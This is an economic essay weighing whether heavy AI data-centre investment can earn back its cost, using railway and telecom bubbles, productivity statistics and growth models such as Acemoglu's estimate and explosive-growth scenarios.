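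Shares in communications-equipment makers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, wiping out $793 billion. Telecom companies accounted for about a quarter of all corporate bond defaults by value in 2001, according to the FDIC, the American bank-deposit insurer. In October 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, put the losses at nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion of market value (*Remarks of Michael K. Powell*, 2002). But Odlyzko pointed out in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecom services was still rising after the crash, which mainly hurt suppliers.

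Anthropic's revenue has recently grown twelvefold in a year, about as fast as internet traffic was supposed to grow. The revenue figure is much better evidence than UUNet's traffic figure, because it comes from the company's accounts and counts what customers paid. But internet traffic really did surge in 1995 and 1996, and the mistake was to assume that the surge would last. Anthropic's growth had already slowed by the third quarter. Announcements of "secured" gigawatts are closer to UUNet's mistake, since they measure planned capacity and people may take them as evidence of demand.

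### Railways: useful lines and poor returns

According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), British investors put £43.9 million into railways in 1847, or 7.3% of national income. That was more than twice what the country spent on its armed forces. Government bonds paid about 3% and ordinary company shares about 5%, but a few early railways had earned 10%, and investors expected the new ones to do the same. An index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had risen from £50 to £120 and then dropped to £20.

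Odlyzko gives the average errors in the companies' projections, which make it possible to estimate what the new lines earned. The companies had officially projected a profit of only about 7% of capital, with working expenses at 40% of revenue. For every £100 of planned capital, that means revenue of £11.67. Revenue turned out 30% to 40% lower than projected, expenses took half of it, and construction cost about 50% more than planned. Using the middle of the range for revenue:

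profit = £11.67 × 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ £3.79

return = £3.79 ÷ £150 ≈ 2.5%

A typical new line earned less than a government bond, even though it was carrying passengers. Established companies had bought or leased other lines by borrowing at high rates and issuing preference shares, which are paid before ordinary shares. Lenders and preference shareholders nearly always did well, while ordinary shareholders such as the Brontës lost heavily.

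Railways became as useful as investors had hoped, but much later than they expected. Odlyzko calculates that investors' hopes implied that revenue would rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million a year by about 1850. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. In 1855 the Economist called the railways an honour to the country but, commercially, "great failures". Revenue reached £109 million in 1905, and the network grew to about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, within the range that enthusiasts had expected 70 years earlier.

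This gap between social value and private return is common. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies kept only 3.7% of the value of new ideas in the United States between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to everyone else, mostly consumers. If AI follows that pattern, it could be very good for society and still ruin many of its investors. But a boom can also build the wrong things. The historian William Quinn told Harford that Britain's railway bubble left the country with a badly designed network that has caused problems ever since, whereas much of Europe used central planning.

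Some economists dispute Odlyzko's view that investors were deluded. They have found that dividends, growth and risk can explain railway share prices throughout the period. If they are right, the investors made a reasonable bet, though most still lost money.

### How AI compares

| | British railways, 1840s | American fibre, 1997–2001 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment as a share of national income | 7.3% at the peak | About 0.2%, for fibre alone | Roughly 3% |
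| Life of the assets | Many decades | Decades for ducts, often less for cable | About five years for chips, longer for buildings |
| Use near the peak | Falling revenue per mile | Under 3% of the backbone | Heavy, where there is power |
| Source of money | Mostly shareholders | Largely debt | Mostly cash flow, with debt growing quickly |

The rough figure of 3% comes from dividing the $957 billion that TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend this year by American GDP of about $32 trillion. The spending total includes some investment outside America or unrelated to AI, but leaves out builders such as SpaceX. To match the railways as a share of GDP, AI investment would have to reach about $2.3 trillion a year.

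Odlyzko thinks railway investors should have compared the revenue they needed with the size of the economy, and AI also looks better than the railways on this test. The railway investors needed £60 million, which was more than a tenth of national income. The data centres built from 2025 to 2027 may need almost $900 billion of sales a year, which is under 3% of American national income, and AI companies sell to the whole world. That is a lot of revenue to find quickly, but it is not absurd.

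AI compares worst with past booms on *the lifetime of its assets*. A railway could still be useful if its traffic took decades to arrive. If the cost of computing falls by 29% a year, a chip that stands idle for three years loses almost two-thirds of its earning power. Servers and networks make up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, so a crash would leave much less of lasting value than the railway mania did. The buildings, grid connections and power plants would still be useful, as the ducts were after the fibre boom. Carriers apparently never used much of the cable they laid around 2000, because better cable became available, but they could pull the new cable through empty ducts left from the boom.

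A glut of AI capacity might end sooner than the fibre glut did, because surplus chips would soon be out of date, whereas surplus fibre stayed in the ground and could hold prices down for years. A shorter glut would help new investors, though not those who had bought the surplus chips.

AI compares most favourably with the earlier booms on *use of capacity*. Telecom companies' cables were mostly empty, whereas Anthropic has been paying high prices for computing at short notice and CoreWeave has reported that its five-year-old chips were fully booked. Even so, congestion today is a poor guide to demand after the next round of building. In late 1998, SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, had a badly overloaded link to the United States. It tripled the link's capacity within a month, but traffic grew faster only briefly before returning to its usual rate. Over almost five years, according to Odlyzko,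 traffic grew 88% a year and capacity 165%, so the share of the link in use fell steadily. Busy chips are also weaker evidence of demand than full trains, because the chips may be doing research rather than serving customers.

The railways' debt was fairly safe because ordinary shareholders took most of the losses. Quinn argues that a bursting bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s. But there was a severe financial panic in 1847, which many people at the time blamed partly on railway spending. Telecom companies relied much more on borrowing, and by some estimates they were struggling with nearly $1 trillion of debt in 2002. AI's largest builders are safer than the telecom start-ups were because they have big profits from other businesses, though their borrowing is growing quickly.

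### The booms that paid

Arguments from history usually rely on a few famous disasters, which people remember better than the investments that worked. This makes failure look more likely than it is. Railways, fibre and nuclear power also differ from AI in so many ways that critics and enthusiasts can each choose the similarities that suit their argument. Odlyzko thinks comparing AI to railways is too kind to AI because, as he told Harford, people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

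Sceptics have also made large mistakes. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T to expect 800,000 mobile-phone subscribers in the United States in 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million, over 120 times as many. A telephone company that trusted the forecast would have missed a very profitable business.

Britain also had a railway mania in the 1830s, about half the size of the later one. Share prices collapsed then too, but the lines succeeded a few years later, and investors who had held on did well. Forecasters had estimated demand by counting existing road and canal traffic, and their estimates were remarkably accurate. When critics warned of disaster again in 1845, investors remembered that the previous warnings had been wrong. They treated falling share prices as a temporary effect of construction, as in the 1830s, and kept paying for new lines until the dividends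 failed in 1849.

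## Economic models and productivity data: how much growth AI can bring

Investors in AI depend on economic growth, as investors in the railways did, but they need it much sooner. So far, most of the growth that economists can trace to AI has come from building data centres. Once construction levels off, it stops adding to growth, so the fourth proposition, that growth will repay the investment, depends on how much more people can produce by using AI.

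### Growth from building data centres

American investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI. National statistics don't list AI investment separately, so the researchers extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributed everything above it to AI. They added data-centre construction and their own estimate of networking equipment. If companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, the true figure is higher. The figure used in the comparison with railways is larger, at roughly 3%, because it counts nine companies' capital spending worldwide.

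Much of this money goes abroad. The standard formula for GDP shows why that matters:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys a $4 million rack of servers assembled in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $4 million, so GDP doesn't change. Building the data centre does add to American GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) subtracts imported equipment from technology investment's contribution to growth in 2025. This lowers the contribution to annualised growth in the first quarter from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. Over the first nine months of the year, technology investment still supplied about a fifth of growth after the correction. The correction may subtract slightly too much, because the statistics can miss income that American chip designers earn on hardware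 made abroad.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. The figure only adds up what buyers spent, though commentators often cited it as proof that AI was holding up the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data centres, and found that they had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices, which make shareholders richer and readier to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%. The model implies that if those share gains disappeared, GDP would fall by roughly the same amount, and faster.

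The effect is small partly because the economy was already near full employment. More spending on data centres then pushes up prices and interest rates, which discourages other investment. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% and computer investment at 37.4%, but housing investment fell by 3.3% (Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November that the buildout was raising inflation and that any relief from higher productivity would come only "in the future" (Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

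Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent 1.4% of GDP on computing infrastructure every year, that spending would grow no faster than the rest of the economy. Any extra growth would have to come from what the data centres produce.

Some of that output enters GDP at once, such as a consumer's ChatGPT subscription, which counts as consumption. A car maker's subscription is an input to its cars, so it adds to GDP only if the company makes more or better cars with it. Carpinelli and colleagues expected sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment had, because a rack that cost $4.5 million to install could rent for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Those figures are based on published prices and constant use, and large customers negotiate much lower prices. AI developers' sales are still far below the industry's capital spending.

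### What productivity data can and cannot detect

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Because quarterly figures can be revised this much, it helps to look at longer periods. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, and has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is well above the 1.5% rate of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947.

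Productivity can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with better technology:

growth in output per hour = more equipment per worker + a more skilled workforce + harder use of people and machines + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is what remains after economists subtract the other three. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, made this calculation for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco:

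| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Growth in total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Extra equipment and harder use of existing resources account for 1.3 points of the recent 2.5% productivity growth. New servers count as equipment, so part of the improvement may again come from building data centres rather than from using AI. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast as it has since 2023. The latest quarterly figures in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* show a fall of 0.42% in the year to mid-2026, after adjusting for how hard resources were used. These figures end before the strong third quarter, which could change the result.

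If AI were responsible for the faster growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most, but the evidence for this is mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But Li found that among the four industries with the highest adoption (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services clearly contributed more to national growth in 2024–2025 than in 2006–2019. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but those industries had been ahead for years.

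Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported larger improvements than their companies' figures showed. The main model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* links AI to higher productivity, but the finding is less robust when the researchers date AI's spread differently.

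A large gain on one task can easily fail to raise a company's output. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI halves that time, saving 15% of the week. If security reviewers can't check new features any faster, the company releases no more of them. Managers may eventually hire more reviewers or change the review, but that takes money and time. Meanwhile, measured productivity can even fall, because staff are learning and reorganising instead of producing.

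*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. It also predicts large and lasting effects later. Furman thinks a small increase has started and is visible "if you squint". Both judgments fit the data, because economists could not yet distinguish a national effect of a few tenths of a percentage point a year from ordinary variation, even though an effect of that size would be worth a great deal of money.

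### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Forecasts of future gains therefore have to rely on models. According to the trade publication AI News, a White House report collected estimates ranging from single-digit percentage gains to 20% within a decade, along with extreme scenarios in which AI replaces human labour and gains exceed 45%.

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published that year, he started from a standard result in economics called Hulten's theorem. For a small improvement, the gain to the whole economy equals the share of the economy it affects times the average cost saving there. Acemoglu filled in the numbers as follows:

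tasks that AI could affect (19.9%) × share worth automating within ten years (23%) ≈ 4.6%

saving in labour cost (27%) × labour's share of the cost (53.5%) ≈ 14.4%

gain in total factor productivity: 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07% a year. He then lowered the total estimate to about 0.53%, because many tasks in the early experiments were easy to learn and had clear measures of success, and he expected smaller savings on harder tasks.

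American output is about $32 trillion a year, so Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.66% would be worth about $210 billion a year. Businesses would not willingly pay AI companies more than AI saved them, yet the data centres built from 2025 to 2027 may need almost $900 billion of sales a year. Even a 0.66% gain in world output, which is about $120 trillion, would be worth only $790 billion, and AI companies would have to collect all of it. Consumers who pay for AI themselves would add some sales, but if Acemoglu's estimate is about right, most of this investment will probably not earn back its cost.

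His inputs describe the AI of 2023. The 27% is the average result of two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, both using models that now look very weak. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision that estimated where a custom system would be cheaper than a worker. General models need much less custom work, and the price of a given level of AI has since fallen enormously. The 19.9% depends on a list of tasks that researchers thought early language models could speed up, and that list leaves out most of what agents can now do.

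Acemoglu had to choose inputs for a ten-year period, but the *Remote Labor Index* shows how quickly such inputs can change. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and had people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

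The index cannot replace his inputs, because it covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet. A client also has to identify which 41% of the results are good. If checking a project takes a third as long as doing it, and the client must redo the other 59%, total labour falls by only about 8%. At a success rate of 80%, it would fall by 47%. Savings can therefore stay small for a long time and then rise quickly, which may partly explain why AI's test scores are only weakly linked to national productivity.

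More generous inputs give a very different answer. If AI affected half of all tasks, if 80% of those were worth automating and if the labour saving were 50%, the gain would be:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.535 ≈ 10.7% over ten years, or about 1% a year

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different readings of the evidence. Their middle estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to growth each year, as much as Acemoglu expected over ten years. After a decade, American output would be about 7% higher, or more than $2 trillion a year, which would leave plenty of room for AI companies to be profitable. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers and attributes the disagreement to their inputs.

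Acemoglu helps to direct that centre. He told MIT News in December 2024 that half a percent in ten years was better than nothing but disappointing compared with the industry's promises. His main objection was that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into giving them better information, and he thinks changing that balance could make the gains larger. Neither his estimate nor Aghion and Bunel's includes much growth from scientific discoveries or new products, because the formula measures savings on tasks that people already do. It is not obvious how the formula would count OpenAI's mathematics results.

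### Building workers like machines

The formula also assumes that AI changes costs slightly while the economy otherwise works as before. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers what would happen if AI could do nearly everything workers do. It defines explosive growth as roughly ten times the recent rate, or about 30% a year for the world economy. Erdil and Besiroglu have since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer.

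Their argument starts from an ordinary equation for output:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.35 × *L*^0.65

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 27%, because each worker has more machines than they can use well. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. A country can build more machines at any time, but new workers take about twenty years to raise, and richer parents have not chosen to have more children.

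If AI can substitute for workers, companies can buy labour as they buy machines. Capital and labour then grow together, and nothing in the equation slows them down. The growth rate becomes:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

If each dollar of chips and machines produces 80 cents a year, owners reinvest half of that 80 cents, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, growth is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 30% a year.

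A second loop would make growth speed up. Some AI workers would do research and raise *A*, so doubling the inputs would more than double output, and the next doubling would take less time. Erdil and Besiroglu think something like this happened over most of human history, when more people produced more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. The loop ended when families became richer and smaller. AI workers would restore it, because their number depends on how much people spend on them.

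To see why the returns could be so high, suppose one H100-equivalent could do the job of an office worker who produces $60,000 a year. At Epoch AI's construction costs and Abilene's ratio of chips to power, it would cost about $31,000 to install, including its share of the building, and would pay for itself in about six months. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that a single chip could do the job, which nobody has shown. The price of office work would also fall as chips did more of it, perhaps to little more than the cost of the chips.

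Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea of explosive growth, including regulation, slow automation and shortages of physical inputs, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive alone. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it. They were least sure about regulation and physical bottlenecks, which are also the parts of the economy that simple equations describe least well.

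Epoch AI turned the argument into a model called *GATE*, published in March 2025. In the first part, spending on chips and research increases the effective amount of compute. In the second, more compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks. The third calculates the resulting output, which people divide between consumption and investment in more compute. The model then finds the level of investment that makes people best off over time. With its default settings, the best amount to spend on AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, fifty times the announced cost of Stargate and roughly a fifth of the world's yearly output.

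Workers earn around half of the world's $120 trillion of output. If AI could do all of that work cheaply, having it a year earlier might be worth about $60 trillion, and a 10% chance of achieving this would justify spending $6 trillion. By this reasoning, even a small chance of full automation would justify investing much more than is invested today.

GATE calculates what would be best for society, assuming everyone knows how much compute automation requires. Investors don't know this, and they would collect only part of the benefit. If they kept 3.7% of it, the share Nordhaus estimated for past innovators, a $60 trillion benefit would bring them about $2.2 trillion. So investors could be putting more money into AI than is in their own interest, even if society would benefit from more investment.

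### Bottlenecks

The main economic argument against predictions of explosive growth is that output depends on many inputs, and people need some of each. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies this old idea to AI. American farms became vastly more productive in the twentieth century, but demand for food grew much less. Food got cheaper, farming shrank as a share of the economy, and growth came to depend on industries where productivity had risen less, such as health care and education. Similarly, AI could make automated work cheaper, leaving the remaining human tasks as most of the cost.

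How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Above 1, people can eventually do without the scarce input. Below 1, it limits everything. At 0.5 the arithmetic is easy:

output = 1 ÷ (*s* ÷ *x* + 1 − *s*)

Here *s* is an input's original share of costs and *x* is its supply as a multiple of the original amount. If *s* is 20% and the input becomes free and unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times its original level, so the economy is only 25% bigger.

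Similarly, suppose a drug company takes ten years to develop a new drug, with two years for design and eight for clinical trials. If AI cut the design time to zero, each drug would take eight years, so the same laboratories and trial centres could produce 25% more drugs. A more capable AI would make no further difference unless it could shorten the trials.

Altman called intelligence and energy the two main limits on human progress. The formula makes it possible to ask how much an unlimited supply of each would add. Americans spend about 6% of GDP on energy. Workers receive 52.7% of business output, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose half of that pays for thinking work that AI could do at a computer. The gains in output would be:

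| Unlimited input | Share of costs | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6% | 3% | 6% | 28% |
| Thinking work | 26% | 14% | 35% | 230% |
| All labour | 53% | 38% | 113% | 1,950% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited energy and unlimited thinking work would together raise output by 47%. That would be one of the largest economic gains in history, but it would be far from enough to give people anything else they want, because they would still need land, materials, buildings and other people's time. Robots matter so much to Altman's argument because they would extend automation to the last row of the table and to the machines.

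Energy matters more when it is scarce. At the same elasticity, doubling the supply of energy raises output by about 3%, while halving it cuts output by almost 6%. Cheap power is therefore valuable mainly because a shortage could stop other things from growing, including AI.

The argument's weakness is that small changes in the elasticity make an enormous difference, as the last column shows, and nobody knows its value for an economy full of capable AI. The elasticity probably rises with time. For example, a drug company that cannot shorten its trials this year might replace some of them with simulations in ten years, if regulators agree. People also have a stronger reason to remove a bottleneck as it becomes more expensive. Aghion and his co-authors accept that human labour would no longer be a bottleneck if AI and robots could perform every task.

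Growth can be fast even if the total gain is limited. If automating all labour raised output by 113% over ten years, that alone would make output grow by almost 8% a year. America has never sustained anything close to that rate in peacetime. The extra output would more than cover the cost of the data centres, provided their owners received a reasonable share of it.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to choose realistic numbers for their model by studying past automation in the United States. They found that machines had improved much faster than people, and that most of the benefit of automation came from shifting tasks from people to machines. When their model automates both production and research, growth speeds up, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.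 They attribute this to *weak links*, the tasks that people still perform and that hold back the rest.

A 4% gain in today's American economy is about $1.3 trillion a year, so even this cautious model allows for a very large AI industry. But Anthropic alone has promised to pay about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, when most of the gain in the model would still be years away. The model also bases the speed of automation on the past, and that speed is what has changed most since 2023.

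### Slow institutions and fast mathematics

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say they think AI's effects depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They also see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

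The usual historical example is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors supplied half of the mechanical power in American factories only around 1920, about four decades after the first central power stations opened. Early adopters replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts that ran through the building, which saved little. The big gains came when companies gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. That often required a new building and managers who had learned to think differently.

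Many firms seem to be at an early stage with AI, like factories before they were rebuilt for electricity. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, and Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. But AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a company needs no new building to use it, and Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower ones. This is harder in medicine, law and government, where incumbents or regulators decide who may do the work.

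Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, moved in the other direction that month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

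Mathematics is also the best example of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's point, because a computer can check a proof. Results in AI research are harder to check, but developers can measure whether a new method lowers a model's loss. Hospital managers have no such test, and the effects of a bad decision may take years to appear. Patel's forecast is therefore more convincing for AI research than for every field. If it is right about AI research alone, better methods could quickly make AI cheaper and more capable, which would help with the harder fields.

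The compute available for experiments may limit how much AI can speed up research. If a thousand AI researchers share the chips that a hundred people used before, each can run only a tenth as many tests. They might choose their tests better, or find methods that work at small scale. But if large experiments are essential, progress will depend on how fast companies can build computing capacity, even when the research is automated.

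Neither side denies that AI could eventually raise output a great deal. Lenders care more about the next five years, when AI may be able to do much more work than most organisations have arranged to give it.

### How long energy use can grow

Ecological critics raise the more basic objection that nothing physical can grow exponentially for long. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that worldwide AI capacity will grow by 64% to 70% a year. If it grew at that rate from today's 44 GW or so, in about nine years AI would use as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Growth in AI's power use must therefore slow by the mid-2030s unless the world's electricity supply grows faster than it ever has.

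Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, extends the argument to the entire economy in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 article. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20,000 GW, while the Earth absorbs about 120 million GW of sunlight. The time it takes for human energy use to reach some fraction of that sunlight depends on the growth rate:

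| Growth in energy use per year | Years to 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 180 | 380 |
| 30% | 16 | 33 |

One percent would heat the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far. Energy use would reach that level in the twenty-third century at an ordinary growth rate, but in the 2040s if it grew 30% a year. Clean fusion power would not help, because the heat comes from using the energy, whatever its source. Solar power is partly an exception, since it uses sunlight that would mostly have become heat anyway, but it needs a lot of land.

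The usual reply is that the economy can grow without using more energy. American output has risen by about two-thirds since 2000 while energy use has hardly changed, though imports account for some of that. AI gives a stronger example. Suppose 3.6 billion H100-equivalents could do as much work as the world's 3.6 billion workers. At the efficiency of the Abilene data center, they would need about 2,900 GW, close to the average output of all the world's power stations. If chips kept doing 40% more work per watt each year, the same computing would need only a sixth of that power in about five years.

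Murphy answers that efficiency cannot improve forever, and that an economy growing on a fixed supply of energy would have to spend an ever smaller share of its income on energy, which nobody can do without. The bottleneck formula supports this. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise only to 1 ÷ 0.06, or about 17 times its present level, if energy supply and efficiency stay fixed and everything else becomes unlimited. Output would reach that level in about 140 years if it grew 2% a year, and in 11 if it grew 30%.
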